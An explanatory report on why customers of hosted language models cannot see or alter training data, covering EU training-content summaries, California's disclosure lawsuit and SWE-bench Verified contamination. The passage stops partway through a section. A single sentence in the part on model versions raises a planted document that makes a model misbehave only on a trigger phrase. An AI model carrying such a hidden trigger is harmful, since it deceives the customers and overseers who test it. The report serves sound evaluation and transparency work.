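# Why organisations that build on hosted language models cannot control the training data, and how testing can compensate

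## What a customer of a hosted model can and cannot change

A large language model is a computer program that takes text, such as a question, and calculates, one short piece at a time, what is likely to come next. The companies with the strongest models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mostly keep them on their own servers and charge other organisations to send text in and get text back. A model offered this way is called a hosted model. The company that trains and runs it is the provider, and the organisation that builds a product on it is the customer.

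A hypothetical insurer wants an assistant that reads incoming claims, summarises them and recommends whether to pay, ask for more evidence or pass the file to a fraud investigator. The insurer rents a hosted model, writes the instructions, supplies its policy wording and sees every answer, but it never sees the text from which the model learned what a claim is or what a suspicious one looks like.

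*Language-Models-as-a-Service* (La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues, 2023) reports that customers of hosted models receive only the text the model produces, get no information about the training procedure or training data, and cannot inspect or modify the model's internal state. The paper groups the consequences under accessibility, replicability, reliability and trustworthiness, and points out that the most powerful models are also the hardest to analyse.

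### How text becomes weights

A model consists of weights, usually many billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Training sets these numbers in two broad stages.

The first and largest stage is pretraining. The provider gathers text from web pages, books, computer code and purchased collections, strips out some of the repetition and cuts the rest into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model then works through the text, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training rewards a high probability for the token that really did come next. In symbols, if θ stands for all the weights and x₁, x₂, … for the tokens of a document, each step makes the change

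θ ← θ − η ∇ [ −log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) ]

The quantity in brackets is the penalty, which is the negative log-probability of the true next token. The penalty is about 0.7 if the model gave that token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred. The gradient, ∇, is the direction in which the penalty rises fastest, so the minus sign moves every weight a little the other way. The size of the move is η. In practice the provider averages over a large batch of text before each move, and makes a very large number of moves.

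After the first stage of training, the model predicts text well but does not reliably follow instructions. The second stage, post-training, shapes its behaviour. Anthropic describes this process in its privacy policy on training. The model writes several responses to a prompt, human reviewers judge them for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy, and further training moves the model towards the responses they preferred. The company also trains on prepared examples of good answers and a set of written principles. All of this is training data too, and customers cannot see it either. An insurer that worries only about what the model read on the web overlooks the influence of the reviewers' judgements.

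### Why nobody can take one document out again

Suppose the pretraining text included a forum post claiming that people from a certain town fake their burglaries. The post is not stored in any one place in the finished model. Training on it changed a vast number of weights by tiny amounts, and training on every later document changed the same weights again. Each later change depended on the values of the weights at the time, and so depended slightly on the post. Subtracting the original change would therefore leave its effects on later training in place. The same claim may also have appeared on hundreds of other pages.

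According to Anthropic's policy, models do not store text like a database and do not consult the original data after training. This is true but incomplete, because models can also memorise training data and output whole passages of it. Extracting a passage shows that it left a trace in the model, but does not locate a set of weights that the provider could delete without disrupting everything else those weights do.

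To remove a document's influence exactly, a provider would have to retrain the model from scratch without it. For a large model, this is so expensive that nobody does it for one forum post. Researchers are developing cheaper methods, called "machine unlearning", that adjust the weights so that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on the document, but it is hard to verify that the influence is completely gone. Providers acknowledge this difficulty. Anthropic invites people to report false statements that its models make about them and promises to make a reasonable effort, but adds that a correction "may not always be possible" because of the models' technical complexity.

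An episode at OpenAI in 2026 shows how a provider's training can give a model unintended habits. Beginning with GPT-5.1, the company's models often mentioned goblins and gremlins. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175 percent after that model's launch. An optional style called "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions. A reward signal in post-training had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures, and the habit then spread beyond the style in which it had been rewarded. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's explanation that later training can spread a rewarded tic, especially when the company reuses the model's own outputs as training data.

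OpenAI retired the style, removed the reward and filtered training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it had the same habit of mentioning goblins. For its coding product, OpenAI added a written instruction telling the model to mention them less. Although OpenAI owned the weights, the data and the reward signal, it used a tool that any customer has to change the behaviour of a model it had already trained. A tendency to doubt certain claimants would be harmful and harder to spot than mentions of goblins.

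### Why the data stays closed

The obvious reason to withhold details of training data is commercial advantage. La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in the journal version of their paper, describe a dilemma for companies that have good techniques but less computing power than their largest rivals, because those rivals can take whatever the companies publish and use it at greater scale. The paper makes this point about code, but a recipe for selecting and mixing training data is at least as easy to copy.

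Copyright is another reason providers don't disclose their training data. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A provider that published a full list of its sources would give future plaintiffs evidence. The public has less sympathy for this reason than for the others, though any company's lawyers would advise against publishing such a list.

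Keeping training data secret also protects people and businesses other than the provider. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that its training material incidentally contains names, contact details and biographical information, and that some of the material comes from non-public datasets obtained from businesses. Publishing all of it would expose that personal information a second time and would probably breach the agreements under which the businesses supplied their data.

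The size of the training data also limits what access to it would achieve. La Malfa and colleagues put pretraining sets at billions or even trillions of tokens. One trillion tokens is roughly 750 billion English words, which would take a person about 17,000 years to read at 250 words a minute, eight hours a day. A customer with full access would still need a search index and a good idea of what to look for.

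These are strong reasons not to publish the data, but much weaker reasons not to answer questions about it. La Malfa and colleagues suggest a registry in which a researcher could check whether particular test questions appear in a model's training set without seeing the set itself. That would expose no personal data and reveal little of the training recipe. The EU's AI Act has since required providers to publish a summary of their training content, but the insurer cannot use a summary to check for particular test questions.

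### What the customer controls

Customers of a hosted model, such as the insurer, keep their duties under the EU's data-protection regulation even though they cannot see inside the model. *Data Protection and Large Language Models*, a chapter of European training material for data-protection professionals, describes how the provider can modify the model but does not know each customer's circumstances, while the customer knows them but cannot modify the model. The table lists what customers have to work with.

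| Control | What it can do about a fault from training data | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model and snapshot | Avoid a model that fails the customer's own tests; keep a tested version in use until its retirement date | Reveal which data caused the failure, or ensure that a rival model, trained on much the same web, lacks the fault |
| Instructions | Tell the model to disregard a claimant's name or to apply a stated rule | Erase the learned association, or guarantee that the model follows the instruction every time |
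| Documents supplied at run time | Put the current policy wording in front of the model, so that the answer need not rest on older text it learned | Keep learned assumptions out of the answer, above all where the document is silent |
| The provider's fine-tuning service | Shift the model's behaviour on cases that resemble the customer's examples | Remove anything from the original data, or reach cases unlike the examples |
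| Output checks | Stop a wrong sum, a missing clause or an unsupported accusation before it reaches the claimant | Detect a pattern that is visible only across thousands of answers, or improve the next answer |

A snapshot is a dated version of a hosted model that the provider promises not to change before retiring it. It is the customer's best protection against unexpected changes, but it is temporary. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, and reserves the right to give less notice for safety or legal reasons. Its GPT-5 snapshot of August 2025 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, sixteen months later. An insurer that spent six months validating an assistant on that snapshot would get less than a year of use from it.

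Some companies publish models whose weights anyone can download. A customer that runs such a model on its own machines can keep the same version for as long as it likes, but it also takes on the work of running the model and needs the expertise to do so. Downloadable weights rarely come with the training data, and the insurer would find it no easier to remove the forum post about burglaries from a model stored on its own disk.

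### Fine-tuning, and who still sells it

Of the controls in the table, fine-tuning looks most like a way to repair the model. The customer uploads example inputs with the outputs it wants, the provider trains the model a little further on them, and the customer gets a private variant.

The usual tuning method leaves the original weights unchanged. Google Cloud says its supervised tuning produces a new model that combines "the newly learned parameters with the original model". In a common technique called LoRA, if W is a block of the original weights, the tuned model uses W + BA, where B and A are two thin blocks that the tuning job learns. For a W of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and thin blocks 16 numbers wide, the job trains about 131,000 numbers and leaves the 16.8 million in W as pretraining set them.

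Full fine-tuning updates every weight, but it starts from the trained weights and adjusts them towards the new examples, so it does not delete documents either. Google suggests hundreds to thousands of examples for supervised tuning, which is tiny compared with the pretraining text. If the insurer tunes its assistant on a thousand well-decided burglary claims, the assistant will probably handle burglaries better. The insurer would have to test whether the improvement carries over to marine cargo claims. It should also check who decided the thousand claims, because tuning on a biased claims department's files adds that bias to whatever bias the model already had.

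Fewer providers offer fine-tuning than did two years ago. OpenAI closed it to new organisations on 7 May 2026, then in July to those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days, and its remaining customers can start no new jobs from 6 January 2027. A tuned model also stops working when its base model is shut down. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 and the remaining GPT-4o snapshots on 14 January 2027, so a variant of GPT-4.1 trained on 5 January would be usable for only nine days. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its own cloud, gives existing customers longer. Under the schedule it published in June 2026, they can keep training variants of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o4-mini until at least April 2027 and run them until that October. For everyone else, training on those models was to end when the base models retired in October 2026.

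Google still offers supervised tuning, tuning on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and tuning by reward. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, supervised tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on 20 November 2026. The November entries announcing the newer Gemini 4 models do not mention tuning.

Customers appear to have lost the ability to fine-tune Anthropic's Claude. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described Amazon's Bedrock platform as the only fully managed service for tuning Claude models. In July 2026, Claude 3 Haiku was still the only Claude model listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, and only in one American region. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* lists its retirement date in that region as 10 September 2026. The same page rules out new tuning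 jobs on any model in its final "legacy" period. By the end of September, every Llama model from Meta on the July list had either entered that period or been retired, so Amazon's own Nova models were the only text models on the list still open to new tuning jobs.

Amazon also sells a more ambitious service for Nova, called Nova Forge. VentureBeat reports that Reddit used it to integrate its own data and knowledge of its communities into a moderation model. The service lets customers add their data more deeply, but they still cannot remove Amazon's. So an insurer that wanted to begin fine-tuning in December 2026 could consider Nova or some of Google's Gemini models, but not OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

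### Contamination, bias and reliability

Faults from training data reach a customer in different forms, and the insurer's assistant could suffer from all of them at once.

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions, their answers or close copies of them. Suppose the insurer chooses between two models by giving each an old professional examination for loss adjusters, and one scores far higher. If that examination and its answer key have been on a study website for years, the higher score may show only that the provider collected them as training data. La Malfa and colleagues note that removing exact copies would not rule out contamination, because the same information can appear in other words. Failing to find the test in a search also does not prove that the model never saw a variant of it.

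Hosted models are also subject to their own form of contamination, called user contamination, in which the provider trains on what customers type. If an insurer writes a new test and runs it even once through the hosted model, the test may end up in the next version's training data. Providers' terms differ on when they can train on customer inputs. Anthropic lists user inputs among its training sources where the user has opted in, submitted them as feedback or triggered a flag for breaking its usage policy. Customers should read the contract before running a private test on a hosted model.

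Bias is a systematic difference, not justified by the task, in how a model treats people from different groups. The forum post about burglaries is one possible source, and post-training is another. If the reviewers who graded answers found fluent, well-organised English more convincing, the assistant could come to treat claims in halting English as less credible. The insurer's instructions would not mention language or origin, and no single file would reveal the bias, because each referral to the fraud team would have a plausible reason. The bias would be visible in the referral rates, for instance if the assistant referred 9 percent of claims from one group and 6 percent of otherwise identical claims from another.

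La Malfa and colleagues define reliability as the consistency and dependability of a model's results. A customer needs it both between runs and between versions. Hosted models can be inconsistent between runs even when nothing has changed. Most have a temperature setting, which controls how random the choice of each token is, and users reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave varying answers to the same prompt with the temperature at zero. The age of the training data also affects reliability. Every model has a knowledge cutoff, the latest date from which its provider collected training data. If a regulator shortens the deadline for paying claims after that date, the assistant may keep quoting the old deadline until someone supplies the new rule.

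Training data matters again when the provider retires the snapshot and the insurer has to move to a successor trained on newer text and different ratings. An assistant that used to send doubtful claims to a human might now approve them. Someone may also have planted a document in the new data that makes the model misbehave only when a particular phrase appears, which ordinary use would not reveal. For changes that affect everyday answers, La Malfa and colleagues consider permanent regression tests the most viable option, though a costly one. The insurer would keep a fixed set of claims with known correct outcomes, run them through the assistant repeatedly, and compare the results statistically, because answers vary from run to run and a single difference proves little.

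## What the published summary of GPT-6 Astra's training data reveals

OpenAI placed its model GPT-6 Astra on the European market on 3 September 2026. EU law requires a provider to publish a summary of a model's training content by the day the model goes on the market, and OpenAI's seven-page *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September. An insurer deciding which tests to trust and which faults to look for would naturally start with this summary.

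### Why the document exists

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training. Providers must fill in the standard form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, issued on 24 July 2025. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that fails to publish a summary risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

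The Commission designed the template mainly for people with legal rights in the data, such as writers who want to know whether a provider used their books. It also wanted to protect providers' trade secrets, so the template requires more detail about some sources than about others. The answers are still of some use to customers who want to test a model, though the Commission did not have them in mind.

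### Size and dates

The template offers three size bands for text: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. OpenAI ticked the highest, which has no upper limit, so a provider with 11 trillion tokens and one with 100 trillion would tick the same box.

Even an exact total would not show whether a particular test is in the data. If the old examination for loss adjusters has 1,000 questions of 100 tokens each, it contains 100,000 tokens, or one hundred-millionth of 10 trillion. But because the collection is so large, the insurer should assume that the model has seen any test that has been on the open web for years, unless it has evidence to the contrary.

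OpenAI also ticked the top bands for images (more than 1 billion) and for audio and video (more than 1 million hours each). It used some of the recordings as transcripts and captions, so a video of a tutor reading out old examination questions could have reached the model as text.

The date field is more useful. OpenAI says it collected some of the data as late as 6 August 2026, four weeks before the release. If that is right, questions the insurer wrote after 6 August cannot be in the data, so they make a fresh test for this version of the model.

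However, the date is a poor guide to what information the model contains. OpenAI's crawl of the web ended around May 2026, and the summary doesn't break the data down by period. If only a small part of the data dates from the summer, the model may contain very little information about that summer's events. The insurer should not assume that the model reflects a change to claims deadlines that took effect in July.

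OpenAI applies the same disclosures to GPT-6 Astra "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". Under the Commission's rules, a provider that trains a model on additional data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. A test written in October 2026 is fresh for the September release, but the insurer cannot assume it will be fresh for a release the following January without checking whether the data cutoff date has moved.

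### Where the text came from

OpenAI names only one dataset, Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages to which a non-profit organisation regularly adds new crawls. Anyone can search its index by web address, so the insurer can look up the study website that hosts the old examination. If the page is there, OpenAI probably had access to it, although its filters for quality and duplicates may have removed it. If the page is missing, the insurer has learned little, because OpenAI also used other public datasets that it describes only in general terms. These came from public repositories, where researchers usually post their tests, and from online platforms and specialised websites.

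OpenAI does not specify which of Common Crawl's releases it used. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, found the same omission in most of the summaries it had read by August 2026. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) points out that without knowing the release, nobody can work out which web pages a provider had.

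The summary gives the collection period for OpenAI's own crawler, GPTBot, as roughly March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI did not exist until December 2015, so GPTBot cannot have collected the oldest material, and OpenAI does not explain who did. For customers, this means that a public test of almost any age could be in the crawl.

The next field is for the most relevant domain names. The European Commission says providers should list the top 10 percent of all the domains they scraped, or for small companies the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. OpenAI names no domains and instead lists types of site: academic, patent and technical repositories, legal and government resources, document-sharing services, community sites and regional portals.

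If the summary had listed individual sites, the insurer could have checked in a minute for the study website and for the forum with the post about faked burglaries. The summary lists only types of site, including document-sharing services, where students upload past papers, and community sites, which include forums. The insurer therefore has reason to suspect that both sites were used but cannot confirm it. A customer worried about bias can infer that the training data includes a good deal of what strangers write about each other online, but cannot tell which strangers wrote it or exactly how much there is.

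OpenAI describes the training data as multilingual, with strong English coverage and substantial representation of the EU's official languages, but gives no percentages. An insurer whose claimants write in Latvian learns only that the data includes some Latvian. To find out whether the model handles Latvian claims as well as English ones, the insurer would have to submit the same claims in both languages and compare the recommendations.

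The summary is even vaguer about licensed and private data. OpenAI ticked "Other" when asked whether it had commercial licences from rightsholders, and described broad partnerships that may include access to archives. It confirmed that it had obtained private datasets from third parties, and described them as spanning a diverse set of domains. The summary could read the same if the professional body that sets the loss adjusters' examination had sold OpenAI its entire archive, including answers.

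### Data from users, older models and paid experts

The template has separate questions about data from use of the model itself and data from the provider's other products. OpenAI answered "No" to the first, as expected for a model not yet on sale. It answered "Yes" to the second and named ChatGPT and its coding product Codex as sources, subject to users' privacy settings and opt-outs.

That "Yes" means user contamination is possible. If one of the insurer's staff pasted test claims into a personal ChatGPT account in the spring and then typed in the right answers, those claims may now be training data. OpenAI does not mention the paid interface through which businesses use its models, but it introduces its list of products with "such as", so the summary does not rule out data from that interface.

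The synthetic data, which AI models generated, came partly from GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI also used specialised internal models and models from other companies, none of which it names. The synthetic data's purposes include instruction following, reasoning, coding, safety and evaluation.

Synthetic data can pass on contamination from the model that generated it. If GPT-5.5 had memorised the loss adjusters' examination, it could have written practice questions that closely resemble the real ones. The date of a synthetic document does not help identify such questions, because a model can reproduce a ten-year-old question today.

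Habits such as GPT-5.5's goblins can pass from one model to another in the same way. The summary doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra inherited any habits from the older models, but a customer can look for them by keeping every test case that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 got wrong and running those cases first on the new model.

OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification or a fine-tune of an earlier model. A customer moving from GPT-5.6 is therefore moving to a newly trained model, and should repeat its whole validation because earlier reliability results may not hold.

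Finally, OpenAI and its contractors created some of the data themselves. They worked with experienced professionals on examples of real office work, though OpenAI does not list the professions. If claims handlers were among them, the model has learned some of their judgement, good and bad. The model may also score well on tests of professional work because it was trained on similar tasks, even if no test questions leaked. The insurer's own claims could still be unlike anything the professionals wrote.

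In the fields on data cleaning, OpenAI describes filters for quality, safety, duplicates, personal information and illegal content, and says it used a US government list of piracy markets when deciding which websites to exclude. It mentions no step for removing test questions, and it entered "N/A" in the box for any other relevant information about processing.

### How the summary compares with others

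*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out a way to grade these documents. Blankvoort and Pandit work at the Dublin lab, and Gahntz works at Mozilla. They split the template into 242 metrics, each of which checks one piece of information. An evaluator scores each metric 1, 0.5 or 0, weights the scores by importance, and averages them into two grades. The transparency grade covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness grade covers whether people can find the document, understand it and act on it.

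When Blankvoort and colleagues searched in January 2026, they found only five documents to grade, and none came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The document for Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored highest, with 93 percent for transparency and 97 percent for usefulness. The one for Microsoft's Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33 percent for transparency and 25 percent for usefulness, although Microsoft had not labelled it as the summary that the law requires.

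Since then the number of summaries has grown quickly. The AI Accountability Lab had found 39 by early August 2026, just after enforcement began. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80, and the lab had graded 64 of them. It also listed 46 models that, on a preliminary analysis, should have a summary but for which the lab could find none, up from 20 in August. Some of the lab's grades are below.

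| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The lab has graded six OpenAI summaries, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra, and all have the same C+ and D+. Sol and Terra, two versions of GPT-5.6, are on the list of missing summaries, so a customer can trace GPT-6 Astra's synthetic data only part of the way back to its origins. There may be an innocent explanation. The lab noted in August that the law might not require a separate summary for Sol if it is built on Luna, a third version for which OpenAI did publish one.

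The summary received a C+ despite naming only one dataset and no websites, partly because 84 of the 242 metrics concern the document itself and general information such as the provider's name and contact details. The scoring also involves judgement. One researcher graded each summary and another checked the result, which is less demanding than having two people grade it separately. A provider that used few kinds of data also has fewer fields to fill in. Still, the gap between Apertus and GPT-6 Astra is too large for these issues with the method to explain.

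Providers have said little in reply. Blankvoort and colleagues report that in January Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv they were working on understanding the requirements, and that Mistral did not respond. The researchers also contacted the four providers that had clearly published a summary. Only the Apertus team had answered by the time they wrote. It accepted the faults they had found and said it would take them into account next time. The AI Accountability Lab cites a Euractiv report that the AI Office is investigating whether providers comply.

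### The missing question about tests

The template has no field for train-test overlap, the share of a test that appears in the training data, so even a perfect summary could omit what a customer comparing test scores most wants to know. The 242 metrics follow the template, so the grades do not cover overlap either, and an A+ is no evidence that a model's test scores are sound. A provider could report the figure in one of the optional boxes, but OpenAI did not.

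Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, argue that every provider that publishes scores on public tests should also publish either its training data or a measure of how much of the test data appears in it. They compare this measure to the confidence interval reported with a statistical result. Each provider could choose how to measure the overlap, as long as it explained its method.

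Zhang and colleagues examined the leading models of 30 companies and research groups as of September 2024. Only nine met a minimum standard. Four of these had open training data, so anyone could measure its overlap with test questions, and five had published an analysis of the overlap or explained how they filtered test questions out. Anthropic had published no analysis for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. What Google had published for Gemini 1.5 Pro gave too little detail about the method.

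OpenAI's GPT-4 was among the nine, and its case shows why a provider's own figure is not enough. OpenAI had reported strong results for GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, and said there was no contamination. A user then found that the model solved all ten of the pre-2021 problems they tried, but none of the more recent ones. Ten problems is a small sample, but luck is unlikely to explain such a gap. Zhang and colleagues did not judge the quality of each provider's method, but they describe the methods as inconsistent and often not comprehensive.

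Some test authors put a unique sequence of characters, called a canary string, into every file of the test so that providers can find the files and remove them from training data. Customers can also use the string to check a hosted model. If the model can complete the string from its first few characters, it was probably trained on the test, though its training data may have included only a page that quotes the string. Failure to complete the string is much weaker evidence that the model wasn't trained on the test, because copies of the questions often circulate without the string. An insurer that writes its own test could add a canary string at no cost.

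By late 2025, companies had not improved their reporting of the overlap between their training data and the tests they use to evaluate their models' capabilities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness, one of which was whether they measure and disclose this overlap. None did so adequately, including IBM, whose total score of 95 was the highest in the index's three years.

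In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies scored an average of about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Companies became less forthcoming, with 30 percent of those contacted agreeing to submit a report, compared with 74 percent the year before. But the drop in the average score overstates the change, because the 2025 index used stricter criteria for several indicators and added four companies, two of which tied for last place with 14 points.

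A developer with a high total may still not be open everywhere. IBM has a high total, but four of its Granite models are on the Dublin lab's list of models with missing EU summaries.

### What customers can ask for directly

Besides publishing the summary, providers must give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems, under Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act. The Act calls such a company a downstream provider, and the insurer would be one. The documentation must give the downstream provider a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable it to meet its own duties under the Act. The model's provider does not have to make this documentation public.

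The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents. Point 1 is a general description of the model, including its intended tasks, acceptable use policies, release date, licence and the software it works with. Point 2 covers how the model was made and how to integrate it. Under point 2(c), the provider must give information on the data used for "training, testing and validation, where applicable", including its type, where it came from and how the provider curated it.

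Point 2(c) is the part of the Act that comes closest to addressing the insurer's question. It covers testing data, which the public summary does not, and removing test questions from the training set is surely part of curating that set. So the insurer could ask OpenAI whether it removes known test questions, how it does so, and for which of the tests whose scores it advertises.

OpenAI could keep its answer short, because Annex XII does not mention an overlap figure and Article 53(1)(b) allows for the protection of trade secrets. But writing a letter takes little effort and sometimes works. When Zhang and colleagues contacted companies about their models, they obtained new information on overlap for three more models.

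Under the Act, providers of models with a free and open-source licence generally have to publish the summary but do not have to give customers the documentation in Annex XII. The AI Office and national authorities have the most access, because Article 53(1)(a) lets them request technical documentation that includes the training and testing process and the results of the provider's evaluations.

### California's law and the challenge from xAI

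California also has a disclosure law, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI that Californians can use, including free services and releases going back to 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics a provider must address on its website. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the dates of collection, and whether the data contains copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data, but they do not include overlap with tests.

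xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop the law on 29 December 2025. Its first argument is about trade secrets. As Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports, xAI maintains that its datasets are valuable precisely because they are not public. If the state forces it to reveal them, xAI argues, the state is taking its property, which the US Constitution forbids without compensation. The company later added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. California replies that the law requires only high-level descriptions, and that xAI has not identified a single secret it would have to publish.

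xAI's position is harder to credit now that it has published an EU summary for Grok 4.5. The Dublin lab gave that summary a C for usefulness, slightly better than OpenAI's D+. xAI can answer that the two laws differ, and California's does require the sources or owners of datasets. But the company has already told its rivals something about its data, in Europe, and it has yet to point to the harm.

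The free-speech argument is more serious. American law treats a state requirement that a company publish information about its products as compelled speech, and the outcome often depends on how strictly the court examines the law. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three levels of scrutiny. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive. Under the intermediate test for commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. The most lenient test applies to purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures, and most laws pass it. xAI wants the court to apply the strictest test, while California wants a lenient one. xAI also objects that the law is too vague to follow.

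On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win on any of its three arguments, and criticised its reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports. On free speech, he reasoned that the disclosures help people compare the AI models on the market, so they probably count as commercial speech. He then applied the intermediate test rather than the most lenient one, and decided it was too early to say whether the law demands more than it needs to. He also wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", so California could still lose the case.

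xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. At the hearing on 18 November 2026, according to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now. Even if xAI loses it, the constitutional questions will go back to the lower court.

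A group of AI researchers and organisations has urged the Ninth Circuit to uphold California's AI transparency law. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) quotes their brief, which lists benchmark contamination among the things that can stay hidden when training data is undisclosed. They are right, but a provider could cover all 12 of the law's topics in full and still conceal contamination.

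A law requiring providers to disclose what percentage of a public test appears in their training data might be easier to defend in court than its supporters fear. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to demand facts that help people evaluate a model, and to avoid making companies give opinions, such as whether their data is biased. The overlap percentage is such a fact. A provider would also find it hard to call the figure a trade secret, because it reveals almost nothing about the other 10 trillion tokens.

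## How a leading coding benchmark became contaminated

Until providers publish overlap figures, people will find evidence of contamination only by looking for it. In early 2026 OpenAI checked for contamination in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test it had helped create. Providers routinely quoted their scores on the test when they launched models.

### How the test works

Researchers released the original SWE-bench in 2023. It consists of real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects whose code is public on GitHub. For each task, the model receives the original report and the project's code as it stood just before a human programmer dealt with the problem. The model must then edit the code without seeing the human fix, known as the gold patch.

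OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the benchmark's automatic grading. Each task comes with two sets of tests that the model never sees. The first set fails on the old code and passes once the bug is fixed. The second set passes both before and after the fix, so it catches an edit that breaks something else. The model gets credit only if its edited code passes both sets, but the edit need not resemble the gold patch.

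Many of the hidden tests checked for details that the report never mentioned. OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers on each, and removed the 68.3 percent in which any reviewer saw a serious fault. It published 500 of the rest in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2 percent of the new set, compared with 16 percent of the original tasks. When it announced the set, OpenAI warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks already.

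### Why customers relied on the scores

The benchmark's tasks were real work, a model could pass only by producing code that ran, and each model received a single percentage score that could be compared with its rivals' scores. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a survey of 100 chief information officers, which found that external benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model.

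Suppose the insurer also wants a model to fix bugs in its claims system. A model that scores 70 percent on SWE-bench might fix fewer than seven in ten of the insurer's bugs. SWE-bench takes its code from some of the most widely read Python projects on the web, including Django, a toolkit for building websites, so a model could score well partly because it was trained on that code. It would not have that advantage on the claims system, whose code is private.

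### The faults OpenAI found in February 2026

By early 2026 the top score was rising more slowly, from 74.9 to only 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or by the test, and published its findings on 23 February in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. Faults made 82 of the tasks (59.4 percent) extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable person.

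The most common fault, in 35.5 percent of the 138 tasks, was a test that rejects correct solutions because of some detail of how they are written. One task comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its tests require a function named `get_annotation`, but the report doesn't mention that name, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8 percent, the tests require work that the report doesn't describe. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests cover three, because the human programmer had fixed all three at once.

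The 59.4 percent figure applies only to tasks that OpenAI selected because a strong model had struggled with them. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4 percent of all 500. If no model could pass those without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 84 percent, and the best models were already scoring 81 percent.

The faulty tests also give contaminated models a bigger advantage. The report does not give the required function name, `get_annotation`, but a model trained on pylint's later code may well produce it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, from Django, the tests required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the report did not ask for. In its reasoning before answering, GPT-5.2 wrote that such a parameter had perhaps arrived "around 4.1 or 4.2", and Django's developers had introduced it in version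 4.1.

### Questioning models about the test

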